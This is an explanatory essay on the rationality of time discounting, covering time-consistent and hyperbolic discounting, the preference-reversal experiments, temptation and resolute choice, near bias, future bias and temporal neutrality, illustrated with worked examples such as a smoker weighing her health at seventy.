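Strotz's assumption does a lot of work. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop it and let an agent's discount function change as the agent gets older. They are computer scientists interested in artificial agents that maximize reward, but their theorem applies to any discounter. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a single number a(k) such that

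w(k, t) = a(k) × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

As time passes, the agent may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but may not change their proportions. Here is a discounter who meets the condition:

| Seen from | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tuesday | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wednesday | | | 1 | 0.25 |

A person might give Wednesday four times as much weight as Thursday, whether she is judging on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. She never changes her mind, because she attaches her weights to dates rather than delays. But her discounting isn't exponential, because the weights seen from Monday fall by a half on Tuesday, a fifth on Wednesday and three-quarters on Thursday, rather than by a constant proportion. A more natural example from Lattimore and Hutter is an agent who cares equally about everything up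 to a fixed date and not at all about anything after it, as a tenant might care about the garden until the lease runs out.

By contrast, an agent that always looks the same distance ahead can keep changing its plan. Suppose a prize is worth 1/2 if the agent takes it now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on, and that the agent cares only about the current step and the next one. It plans to wait one step and take 2/3, but at the next step it sees 3/4 one step ahead and waits again. Lattimore and Hutter show that it will wait forever and get nothing. An exponential discounter with weight 0.9 per step would wait twice and then take the 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in exponential weights, can make an agent do only slightly worse by the standards of its original plan.

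### Does rationality require exponential discounting?

Many economists and psychologists treat exponential discounting as the rational standard and describe departures from it as errors. The usual evidence is that people asked about both pairs of payments on the same day answer as Ellen does. But Ellen hasn't changed her mind that day. She prefers $100 to $110 in one pair and $110 to $100 in the other, and the payments in the two pairs fall on different dates.

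To explain what is missing, Callender uses three conditions defined by the economist Yoram Halevy. Each requires a person to make the same choice between $100 and $110 in two situations.

| Condition | One situation | The other situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | On 1 June, choosing between payment today and tomorrow | On 1 June, choosing between payment on 1 July and 2 July |
| Consistency | On 1 June, choosing between payment on 1 July and 2 July | On 1 July, choosing between payment today and tomorrow |
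| Invariance | On 1 June, choosing between payment today and tomorrow | On 1 July, choosing between payment today and tomorrow |

Any two of these conditions imply the third. Ellen violates Stationarity, so she must also violate Consistency or Invariance, but we can't tell which from her answers on 1 June. In a study in rural Nigeria that Callender cites, 43.4 per cent of people violated Consistency when researchers asked them at two times, but even more violated Invariance. Those who violated Consistency but not Stationarity tended to be short of cash. Some had lost income they had been counting on, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

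Callender rejects the exponential standard but constructs what he thinks is the best argument for it:

1. A rational person satisfies Consistency, because otherwise a trader could exploit her.
2. A rational person satisfies Invariance, because it is arbitrary to let preferences depend on the date.
3. So a rational person satisfies Stationarity.
4. Stationarity and some standard conditions on preferences together imply exponential discounting, as Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982.

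A trader could exploit Ellen with two trades. Suppose she holds a voucher for $100 payable on 1 July. On 1 June the trader offers to replace it with one for $110 payable on 2 July, for a fee of 50 cents. The swap is worth about 99 cents to her, so she agrees. On 1 July he offers her the old voucher back for $5. By then, $100 that day is worth over $8 more to her than $110 the next day, so she agrees again. She has her original voucher back and is $5.50 poorer.

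Callender replies that Ellen is in danger only from someone who knows that she will change her mind and at what prices, and she may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. Some non-exponential discounters would hardly be in danger. For example, someone who gives three successive periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differs from an exponential discounter only in the last weight, which would otherwise be 0.25. If the periods are long, this difference may not affect any choice she makes in her lifetime.

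A defender of the standard could say, as defenders of the money pump do, that the trader only exposes a fault that is already there. That was a good answer in Nadia's case, because her circular preferences conflicted with each other at a single time. It is less clearly a good answer in Ellen's case, because her preferences are consistent on 1 June and again on 1 July. The conflict is between her June preferences and her July ones, so we need a reason why the later ones should match the earlier ones.

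Callender doubts that there is a general reason. If a man explained that he had bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, we would find him strange, not rational. People learn things, forget things and change their tastes. If the standard required only that their deepest preferences stay the same, nobody could tell from their choices whether they met it. Someone who used to like coffee ice cream and now likes chocolate may always have wanted whichever flavour he would enjoy most, and we could explain away any other change by supposing a similar deeper preference that hadn't changed.

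These examples don't quite fit Ellen's case. The man with the orange car has presumably had ten years of new experiences, but Ellen has learned nothing and likes money as much as before. Callender accepts that consistency is reasonable when so little changes, as when you set an alarm at night for the next morning. That seems right, and it covers many broken resolutions. If a smoker plans at breakfast not to smoke at lunch and then does, usually too little has changed in between to justify it.

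Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, challenge Consistency in another way. They argue that someone who really looks ahead should care about her overall well-being in every future period, not just the pleasures she will have in it. Her well-being tomorrow depends partly on how she expects to fare the day after. Suppose she gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.5 and well-being the day after tomorrow a weight of 0.2. A pleasure the day after tomorrow then counts twice, once directly (0.2) and once through its effect on tomorrow's well-being (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), for a total of 0.45. Today, she counts it 90 per cent as much as a pleasure tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the same weights will lead her to count it only 50 per cent as much as an immediate pleasure. She is therefore time inconsistent because she cares about her future well-being,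 not because she has a weakness for the present.

The premise about Invariance is weaker still. A woman can rationally be willing to wait ten years for a larger sum at thirty but not at eighty, when she may not live to collect it. Defenders of the standard reply that she is discounting for the risk of death, and that their principle forbids only discounting for time itself. Whether delay alone may lower a good's weight is a separate question. Against these defenders, Callender points out that every real person ages and faces risks as time passes, so a rule for people who don't would tell us little about how to discount. He also notes that experimenters can't show that people break the rule, because they would have to control for everything that changes with time.

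The argument fails to show that rational people must discount exponentially, and those who do may still treat their own futures very badly, because an exponential discounter can have any discount rate. If the smoker is thirty and removes 10 per cent of the weight for each year of delay, health at seventy counts for about 1.5 per cent of what health counts for now. She could smoke for the rest of her life without departing from her plan. Another exponential discounter might spend everything she has in one weekend and regret it on Monday, when the pleasures are over and no longer seem worth the money.

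### A risk of unknown size

One good reason to discount a promised reward is that it may never come. If the risk per day that the promise will fail, called the hazard rate (λ), is constant and known, the probability that the promise is still good after t days is e^(−λt). Discounting the reward by this probability is exponential discounting. But people often don't know how great the risk is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observed that people in experiments discount as though the hazard fell with delay, and showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard could explain this.

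The calculation is short. A person who is unsure of λ should average e^(−λt) over all the values it might have, giving each value as much weight as it is likely to be true. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, the average is exactly hyperbolic if the probabilities have the right shape. Suppose that low hazards are more likely than high ones, with density f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that k is the average hazard. Then

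∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), taking the integral over all λ from 0 upwards.

The hazard of any one promise never falls, but promises with a high hazard tend to fail early. A promise that has lasted 30 days is probably fairly safe, so waiting one more day adds little risk.

If this is why Ellen discounts, she needn't change her mind. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, point out that people with Sozou's kind of uncertainty can violate Stationarity and still keep to their plans. Ellen starts with an average hazard of 0.2 a day, which gives the weights in her table. If both promises are still good after 30 days, she has learned that the hazard is probably low, and her weights should become 1/(1 + t/35). On that day $110 tomorrow is worth 106.9 to her, so she waits for it, as she planned. She violates Invariance, but for a good reason, because keeping the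 old weights would mean ignoring a month of evidence.

Sozou's derivation therefore supports hyperbolic weights but not the change of mind they are known for. It also covers only part of what people mean by impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* assumes that a delayed reward is worth its expected value, which leaves out any dislike of waiting itself. On this account, someone certain of both payments would have no reason to prefer $100 today.

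If people's lives are dangerous or insecure, though, the risk may explain most of their discounting. Callender suggests that steep hyperbolic discounting may be perfectly rational for those who can't rely on food, shelter or a long life. If so, it makes more sense to improve their circumstances than to train them to be patient. The smoker can't use the same excuse unless she doubts, for reasons other than smoking, that she will reach seventy.

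### People who choose twice

Many experiments seem to show that people change their minds as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but in most of them people answer all the questions on one day. In one of these, 82 per cent of people preferred a smaller immediate sum to a larger one four weeks later, but only 37 per cent preferred the smaller sum when both were 26 weeks further off. Read and colleagues give an example of why such answers needn't lead to a change of mind. A boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks might take $100 now over $110 in four weeks, so that he can buy her a present. He might also choose $110 in 30 weeks over $100 in 26, since both come too late for the birthday. When those 26 weeks have passed, he will have no reason to switch to the $100.

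To test the prediction properly, researchers have to offer the same people the same choice twice. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, and Varda Haendel did this in 1983 with 23 patients in a substance abuse programme, who chose between some money on Friday and 25 per cent more on Monday. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and then again just before eating. Sayman and Onculer reported in 2009 on 38 business students who chose between sums of money during their classes.

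Read and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the first, 128 people made choices by email on four consecutive Tuesdays. They chose between £20 within a day and £21 in a week, between £21 in one week and £22 in two, and so on. Each week they chose again between the payments that were still to come. One in fifteen received what they had chosen. In the second, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon voucher in three weeks and a $21 voucher in five. Three weeks later the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, with the $20 voucher available within the hour.

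| Experiment | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Onculer, money | 29 | 66 |
| First email experiment, money | 44 | 42 |
| Second email experiment, vouchers | 19 | 20 |

If people discounted hyperbolically, most switches should be towards the sooner reward. In the two email experiments, switches were evenly split between the sooner and the later reward. Read and colleagues estimated that the true share of switches towards the sooner reward lies between 43 and 58 per cent. When asked why they had switched to the sooner voucher, many people mentioned something they hadn't foreseen. One had just given notice at work and felt short of money, and another had remembered her husband's birthday.

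The experiments have limits. Of the 187 people who began the first one, 59 didn't answer every week, and they may have been worse than the rest at sticking to plans. The stakes were also tiny, and people don't enjoy an Amazon voucher until they spend it. A defender of hyperbolic discounting could say it applies to things we enjoy at once, such as the snacks, where almost all the switching went one way.

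Read and colleagues have another explanation for the snacks. People who smell bacon frying want it because of the smell, not because they could have it soon. In an odourless room, they might choose fruit over bacon even if both were available immediately. Similarly, a friend opening a packet beside the smoker may give her a craving that she didn't feel when she made her resolution. If that is why she breaks it, a discount function fitted to her behaviour would misdescribe her. But she would still have to decide what to do when she wants something she had planned to refuse.

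### One episode, two or none

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a woman about to take a coffee break. She would most like to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work. She would rather watch none than two, because two would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode, she would most like to watch another, but she would still rather have watched one than none. Once the break is over, she returns to her original ranking. What she does depends on what kind of chooser she is.

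| Chooser | What she does before the break | What she ends up watching |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to watch one, and doesn't foresee that she will want another | Two |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would watch a second, and so doesn't start | None |
| Resolute | Decides to watch one, and stops although she wants another | One |

The naive chooser resembles the person Strotz called a spendthrift, who keeps revising his plans without realizing that he will do it again. The sophisticated chooser follows what Strotz called consistent planning, choosing the best plan she will actually carry out. She avoids the worst outcome but still does oddly badly, because she watches no episodes even though at every moment she would rather watch one than none.

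She could do better by limiting her later choices. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who joins a pension scheme that takes money from her pay and requires a month's notice to leave. By the time she can get the money, the temptation to spend it will have passed. The woman at her coffee break could ask a colleague to take away her laptop after one episode. These devices require time, money or favours, while the resolute chooser gets the same result without them. But she seems to act against her own preference when she stops, and it isn't obvious that this is rational.

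### Whether giving in is irrational

Ainslie thinks preference reversals like Ellen's help explain addiction, even when no craving is irresistible. A smoker who cares about her health can smoke one cigarette after another, even though she plans not to smoke each one and regrets it afterwards. Ainslie suggests that willpower is a kind of cooperation between a person's successive selves.

One way to cooperate would be to treat each choice as deciding a whole series. Suppose that Ellen will have to choose between $100 at once and $110 a day later every week for twelve weeks, starting today. If she thinks of today's choice as settling all twelve, taking the $100 every time is worth 263.1 to her and waiting every time is worth 263.6. So she waits, although she would take the $100 if she thought only about today. But she would prefer to take the $100 today and start waiting next week, much as a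 smoker might resolve to quit tomorrow. That plan is worth 271.9 to her.

Thoma makes the same objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that a tempted person should follow her preferences about similar cases in the future. The woman at her coffee break may well want to stop after one episode tomorrow. But unless she also wants to treat similar cases the same way, the rule that suits her best lets her make an exception today.

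Another of Gauthier's arguments starts with two farmers who would both gain if they helped each other. The first farmer's crop ripens before the second's. Once the first has been helped, he would rather not help in return, and the second foresees this and doesn't help him. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep an assurance if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never given it. On the same principle, the woman should stop after one episode. Without a resolution, she would have foreseen the problem and watched nothing, and even when tempted she prefers one episode to none.

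Thoma replies that the cases differ because each farmer wants the same things throughout, whereas the woman's ranking changes. When she is tempted, the policy she then ranks highest is one that allows two episodes. Gauthier's principle also has a strange implication in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you will receive the money before you have to drink anything. Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink the toxin if you were wise to plan to, but many people find it absurd to make yourself ill for nothing.

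Edward McClennen defends resoluteness by pointing out that it leaves the woman better off than sophistication does, because she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the temptation. So her earlier and later selves would both gain by cooperating. Thoma asks what these selves are. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the resolution and can ignore it. If they are one person who has changed her mind, she has no more reason to follow her old preference than a farmer has to help a neighbour who no longer wants help.

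Michael Bratman defends sticking to a plan because he thinks there is some rational pressure to do so unless something is wrong with the plan. Plans would be of little use to us otherwise. He adds that a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is finished. The woman will regret the second episode once the break is over, so she should stop after the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says in later work that the pressure may be to change her present preference, in which case she would not have to act against it.

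Bratman accepts that regret isn't always a reliable guide. In an example that Thoma takes from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did. Even if she felt some regret a week later, it wouldn't follow that she should have endured the pain.

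Richard Holton thinks that weak-willed people are irresolute, whereas the traditional view is that they act against their better judgement. On his view, a smoker who resolves to have one cigarette at a party and then has three can be weak-willed even if, by the third, she has persuaded herself that smoking it is best. This seems to describe many lapses more accurately. But it doesn't settle whether she was irrational, because a person can also be too resolute. For example, it would be foolish to refuse an epidural only to prove that one can keep a resolution.

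Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolutions matter so much. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but if she goes on long enough, she will never finish the memo. She has to stop at some point, but she needn't choose that point in advance. She only needs to give up a small pleasure often enough to get the memo written. The smoker can also be rational without a plan, provided she stops in time.

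Thoma thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that what is rational for a person depends on the preferences she has at that moment. We usually explain preferences by deeper concerns. The woman prefers one episode to two because she wants to get her work done and thinks this matters more than the show. If she still cares just as much about her work after the first episode, her new preference misrepresents what she wants. She should stop, and we don't need a special theory of resolutions to explain why. If her concerns have really changed, she has no such reason to stop. Thoma also considers an intermediate case, where her concerns support either ranking equally well. Then she has a reason to pick one and stick to it, because otherwise she may foresee her own wavering and end up watching nothing.

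This is the most convincing of these views, because it explains why resisting temptation often seems rational without requiring anyone to obey a wish she no longer has. But it can still be hard to tell which preference misrepresents the person. It is usually more likely to be the one that lasts only half an hour, though the woman in labour is an exception. It helps to ask how the person would describe her concerns at the moment of temptation. Most smokers reaching for a cigarette, for example, would not say that they have stopped caring about their health.

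If the smoker would say the same, and her concern for her health outweighs what she expects from the cigarette, it is irrational for her to light it, however much she wants to. But she might have given her health at seventy very little weight all along. In that case she isn't giving in to temptation by smoking, and to criticize her we would have to show that she is wrong to care so little about her distant future.

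## Whether later pleasures and pains may count for less

If the smoker has always given very little weight to her health at seventy, and discounts it at a constant rate, she never changes her mind or breaks a plan. She may still be unreasonable, because delay alone may not be a reason to care less about what will happen to her.

Pure time preference means giving a good less weight only because it comes later. Near bias is the preference for having pleasures soon and pains far off, all else being equal. The last condition matters because several other attitudes lead to the same choices.

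### What looks like a preference about time

*Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* (Latham, Miller and Norton 2023) gives the example of Annie, a labradoodle who would rather eat her liver cake now than at the end of the day. She may expect the cake to go stale, somebody else to eat it, or her appetite to be gone by evening. If she would have no preference without these worries, she isn't near-biased. She cares about the time only because it affects whether she gets the cake and how good it will be.

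Risk is the easiest of these to mistake for a pure time preference. Suppose Rosa and Sam are each waiting for a gift that will be worth 100 to them when it comes. Rosa cares equally about all times, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that her gift will be lost. Sam's gift is certain to arrive, but he takes 10 per cent off its value for every year he waits.

| Years to wait | Chance that Rosa's gift survives | Value to Rosa today | Value to Sam today |
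|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 35% | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Nobody could tell Rosa and Sam apart by what they would pay for their gifts. But if someone guaranteed Rosa's gift, she would value it at 100 however long the wait, while Sam would still value a gift in ten years at 34.9. If he also faced Rosa's risk, he would value it at 12.2.

A thirty-year-old smoker may die before she is seventy, but that risk could justify discounting her health at seventy this steeply only if she had about a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, and few thirty-year-olds face a risk that high.

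Changing tastes are another good reason to care less about a later reward. A man of thirty who doubts that he will enjoy nightclubs at seventy shouldn't pay much for a lifetime pass. The smoker can't use this reason to care less about her future health, because she has little reason to think she will mind breathlessness less when she is older.

Some people also want their lives to improve. They would rather go from disgrace to honour than from honour to disgrace, even if both lives contained the same amount of each. Podgorski compares this to wanting to have children after getting married. Both wishes concern the order of events, not how far off they are from now. Wanting one's life to improve favours later goods over earlier ones, so it can't explain the smoker's choice.

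It is hard to say how much of people's everyday impatience is pure time preference. Latham and colleagues cite a review of studies whose estimates of the discount rate ran from 6 per cent to infinity. They also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer to have a pleasure later or a pain sooner, as when someone wants to get a dental visit over with.

### The case for treating all times alike

Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces the criticism of near bias back to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates recommends an "art of measurement" to overcome it. Socrates thinks near pleasures seem greater than distant ones for the same reason that near objects look larger. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou similarly blamed a defect in our "telescopic faculty". But both were describing people who misjudge how good a later pleasure will be. Someone with a pure time preference may know exactly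 how much a distant pain will hurt and still care less about it.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick condemned her preference too. He held that, after allowing for any difference in certainty, "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good". In 1971 John Rawls agreed that a mere difference in time is not a rational reason to care more or less about something. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, adds that Frank Ramsey, who helped found the economists' model of discounting in 1928, denied that it describes how people ought to discount.

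Sidgwick and Rawls shared a view called temporal neutrality. In David Brink's version, the timing of a good or harm matters only if it affects the value of the whole life. A neutralist can therefore prefer a life that gets better over time, if that order makes the whole life better.

Two equally bad toothaches, one next week and one in ten years, show the appeal of neutrality. The smoker will have both, and the second will hurt just as much when it comes, so it is hard to say why it would be less worth avoiding. Adam Smith imagined an "impartial spectator" who sees a person's present and future at nearly the same distance and doesn't share her tiredness or appetites. The spectator would approve of an hour's pain now to prevent two hours later.

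This is the argument from arbitrariness that philosophers use against Garfield, who minds pain more on Mondays, applied to delay instead of the day of the week. Both versions assume that we must have reasons for our basic preferences, which Humeans deny. A neutralist can't avoid that assumption by appealing to the impartial spectator, because a near-biased person can agree that the spectator would choose differently and still ask why she should choose as he would.

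### The case for permitting near bias

A Humean can say that caring more about the near future is a basic preference like any other. It needn't rest on a false belief, and if the discount rate is constant, it needn't lead people to change their minds. Lowry and Peterson could also permit it by treating nearness in time as a neutral ground. Both defences have the drawback of also permitting Garfield's dislike of Mondays.

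Dale Dorsey looks for a defence that wouldn't apply to Garfield. Morality seems to let us favour our families and friends, so perhaps rationality lets us favour the future selves with whom we have similar bonds, and perhaps those bonds are stronger with our nearer selves. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for favouring people don't apply here. We may owe our parents special concern because they raised us, but our future selves haven't done anything for us yet. And we haven't shared any more experiences with next week's self than with the self of forty years from now.

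Dorsey could say that caring more about someone is enough to justify favouring them. But if caring only means giving a person's interests more weight, then a man who favoured people with green eyes would be justified just because he favours them. If caring means something like love, it is not obvious that we love next week's self more than next year's.

Permitting near bias may also make morality more demanding. Sung (2023) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that if we discount our own future, there is some point beyond which we ought to care less about our own well-being than about other people's present well-being. We should then give up some of our distant well-being to relieve their suffering now. A smoker who says that her health at seventy hardly matters to her would find it hard to explain why she spends money on cigarettes rather than on helping someone in pain today.

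### Parfit on connectedness

Parfit suggested that a person's special concern for her own future may depend on psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, intentions, beliefs and values that link her to a later self. Connectedness comes in degrees, so if the smoker has fewer of these links with herself at seventy than with herself next week, it may be rational for her to care less about what happens at seventy. This isn't a pure time preference, because delay matters only if it weakens the links, but it would justify many of the same choices.

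Jeff McMahan supports the idea with an example in which you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, probably happy ones, but would erase your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that accepting the treatment is rational, and he thinks we doubt it because we discount the well-being of someone so weakly connected to us.

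Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment. If some are reluctant, it may be because the treatment would end their concern for the projects they want to finish and the people they want to be with. A person can favour the aims she has now without thinking that a future pain matters less.

Podgorski then offers a case about pain alone. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, but two if he has it while the pill is working. He is only weakly connected to the man he will be that day, so if concern should follow connectedness, it may be rational for him to choose the two hours. Hardly anyone would think it is, which is a strong objection to discounting pain in proportion to connectedness, though it leaves open whether connectedness matters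 in other ways.

Connectedness also doesn't decline steadily with time. A student who is about to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her old views may have more in common with herself in five years than with herself next year. Even if all the links weakened with time, Arif Ahmed argues, they would do so at different rates, and the resulting discount wouldn't be exponential. Suppose that half of a person's links fade by 5 per cent a year and the other half by 20 per cent. Her total connectedness falls by 12.5 per cent in the first year, but by only 5.5 per cent in the twenty-first, when most of the remaining links are the ones that fade slowly. If she always applies this discount starting from the present, she will change her mind about some of her plans, as Ellen did about the $110.

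### Choosing for a self with different values

People can sometimes foresee that a choice will change what they value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses such choices in "Choosing for Changing Selves", a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate that draws on his earlier book of the same name. People who are fairly indifferent to raising children often become devoted to it after having a child. People who emigrate may come to share more of the values of their new country. If someone would rather stay childless now but would be glad to be a parent later, which of these values should guide her decision?

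Pettigrew proposes that a person treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision on behalf of them all. She should give some weight to the values of her future selves, because the decision affects them, and perhaps to those of her past selves, if they made sacrifices for her. She may give somewhat more weight to her present values than to the others.

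A simple case with two selves shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that staying childless is worth 10 to a woman now, and would still be worth 10 to her later if she chose it. Being a parent is worth 4 to her now but would be worth 14 to her once she was one. If she gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, the value of adopting is

4 × (1 − w) + 14 × w = 4 + 10w

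She should adopt if w is more than 0.6. Pettigrew accepts that nothing fixes the weights exactly, so either choice could be rational. The calculation also requires measuring the two selves' values on the same scale, which is about as hard as comparing how much two different people want something. A parent's devotion may make it even harder.

The proposal gives a 30-year-old smoker who cares little about her health now a reason to stop if she expects to care about it a great deal at 70, because she should give some weight to that later concern. She could refuse by saying that only her present values have authority over her. But then she would have to accept that the values she had last year have no authority either, and that any sacrifices her earlier self made for her give her no reason to respect what that self wanted.

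### Pain that is already over

Near bias concerns the future, but people also treat the future differently from the past. Preferring one's pains to be past and one's pleasures to be future is called future bias. In an example of Parfit's, you wake up in hospital and can't remember yesterday. The nurse isn't sure which of two patients you are. One had four hours of painful surgery yesterday, and the other will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most people would hope to be the one who had the four hours. In one study that Latham and colleagues cite, a clear majority preferred ten bad experiences in the past to a single one in the future.

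Many philosophers who condemn near bias accept future bias, and some think rationality requires it. It would seem strange not to mind learning that your operation was still to come. People also tend to assume that future bias is harmless, since nobody can change the past. The past and the future also seem obviously different. As the philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out, when we say "thank goodness that's over" about a headache, we are glad that it is past, not that it ended before some particular date.

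Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say why being past should matter. Our lack of control over the past can't be the only reason, because people want pleasures to be in the future whether or not they can control them. Some philosophers have appealed to the nature of time. If only the present is real, the past and the future are equally unreal, which gives no reason to treat them differently. If reality grows as time passes, past pains exist and future ones don't, which seems to be a reason to care more about the past. The reverse theory, on which the past stops existing and the future is already real, would fit future bias best, but almost nobody believes it.

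Podgorski also imagines a patient who can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel by time machine to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour one there. Few people would choose the longer operation, even though it would be in the distant past. We seem to care about what we still have to go through, whatever its date. The fact that our future experiences depend on our present mental states, while our past ones don't, doesn't seem to justify this. A teacher's beliefs similarly affect her students' beliefs more than her own teachers' beliefs, but this doesn't mean that she should care more about her students than about her teachers.

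### Do the two biases stand or fall together?

Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that condemning near bias while accepting future bias is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should be completely neutral about time. If we have no reason to mind a toothache less because it is ten years away, we also seem to have no reason to mind it less because it happened yesterday. Defenders of the mixed view can point to how sure they are about the hospital case, but they still need to explain why the two biases should be judged differently.

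Greene and Sullivan also try to show that future bias leads to absurd plans. In their example, Jack has won a free dinner, which he can take on any night in the coming week. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the dinner were still ahead of him, and he will regret his choice. The same is true of every night except the last. A future-biased person who wants to avoid regret would therefore put pleasures off until the last possible moment, even if they would be worse by then.

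Podgorski answers that if Jack chose a worse dinner, he would regret it immediately, while both dinners were still in the future. If all the dinners are equally good, picking the last night is not absurd. The argument also assumes that it is rational to put avoiding regret above everything else. Pettigrew gives an example in which one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and another makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. Only the second choice is free of regret, but it means eating something you hate. These replies are convincing, but they don't meet the demand for an explanation.

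Latham and colleagues add an argument from psychology. Their two studies suggest that the biases share at least part of their explanation, and they challenge defenders of the mixed view to find a factor that makes only one of the biases rational. They rightly don't claim to have proved that the biases have the same rational standing, because two preferences can have a common cause even if only one of them is justified.

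### Acting on future bias

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that future bias is not harmless, because it can affect how we trade pleasures and pains for other things, such as money or a tidy garden. In his example, Victoria gives past pleasures and pains a fifth of the weight she gives future ones. She can spend a free hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, an hour of sunbathing 10, and an hour of mowing −10.

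| Choice | Value to Victoria beforehand | Value to Victoria afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbathing | 10 | 2 |
| Mowing | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |

She sunbathes, enjoys it as much as she expected, and then wishes that she had mowed the lawn. In another example, a restaurant asks its guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Victoria would pay $50 beforehand but leaves only $10 afterwards, because the pleasure is now past. Dougherty thinks these changes of mind are irrational, and builds an argument on them:

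1. If a future pleasure is worth a certain amount of some other good to you, the same pleasure should be worth the same amount when it is past.
2. Your preferences should be transitive.
3. So you should be indifferent between a past pleasure and an equal future one.

Under the second premise, Victoria can't reserve her future bias for hospital cases while paying a fixed price for dinners. If a minute of future pleasure and a minute of past pleasure are each worth a dollar to her, she can't consistently prefer one to the other.

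A defender of future bias will reject the first premise. Dougherty accepts that this is reasonable for someone who is more confident about the hospital than the restaurant, but he thinks the examples should still make them less confident. He says that in practice we don't regret a lie-in merely because the pleasure is over. But many people who dread a run are glad afterwards that they went, and would have regretted staying in bed. They seem no more irrational than Victoria after her sunbathing. Her behaviour in the restaurant is odder, though perhaps partly because it seems unfair to pay less for a meal after eating it.

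In an earlier argument, Dougherty showed that future bias can also make people who dislike risk give something up for nothing. In Podgorski's version, Dolores has an even chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Because she dislikes risk, she first takes a nasty-tasting pill that narrows the gap between the outcomes by making the Monday operation ten minutes shorter and the Wednesday one ten minutes longer. On Tuesday she can't remember whether she has had the operation. She takes a second nasty pill, which will shorten a Wednesday operation by ten minutes but cause ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if the operation is already over. This also narrows the gap, since she no longer cares about Monday's pain. The pills cancel out, so she has taken both without reducing her pain in either case. Someone could blame her dislike of risk rather than her future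 bias, or say, as Callender said of Ellen, that being open to exploitation isn't always a fault.

### Discounting for tense

Callender notes that many economists allow a person to discount the future as long as she does it exponentially, and that they ignore the past. Many philosophers forbid discounting the future but allow discounting the past. He thinks these views are less opposed than they seem, because both sides are asking whether it is rational to discount for *tense*, which means letting an event's value depend on whether it is past, present or future, or on how far it is from now.

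An exponential discounter measures delays from the present, but the relative weight she gives any two dates doesn't depend on today's date. Owen, who takes 10 per cent off for each day of delay, always gives 2 July nine-tenths of the weight he gives 1 July. Callender therefore regards exponential discounting as a kind of temporal neutrality.

Extended to the past, Owen's formula oddly gives yesterday a weight of 1.11 and ten days ago a weight of 2.87, so he would rather have pain tomorrow than yesterday. If he instead gave days less weight the further they were from now in *both* directions, he would give Monday more weight than Tuesday before the two days and less weight after them, so he would no longer be time consistent. Future bias is therefore irrational by the economists' own standard of time consistency.

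| View | Near bias | Future bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed view of many philosophers | Irrational | Permitted or required |
| Temporal neutrality | Irrational | Irrational |
| Economists' standard, extended to the past | Permitted if exponential | Irrational |
| Humean view | Permitted | Permitted |

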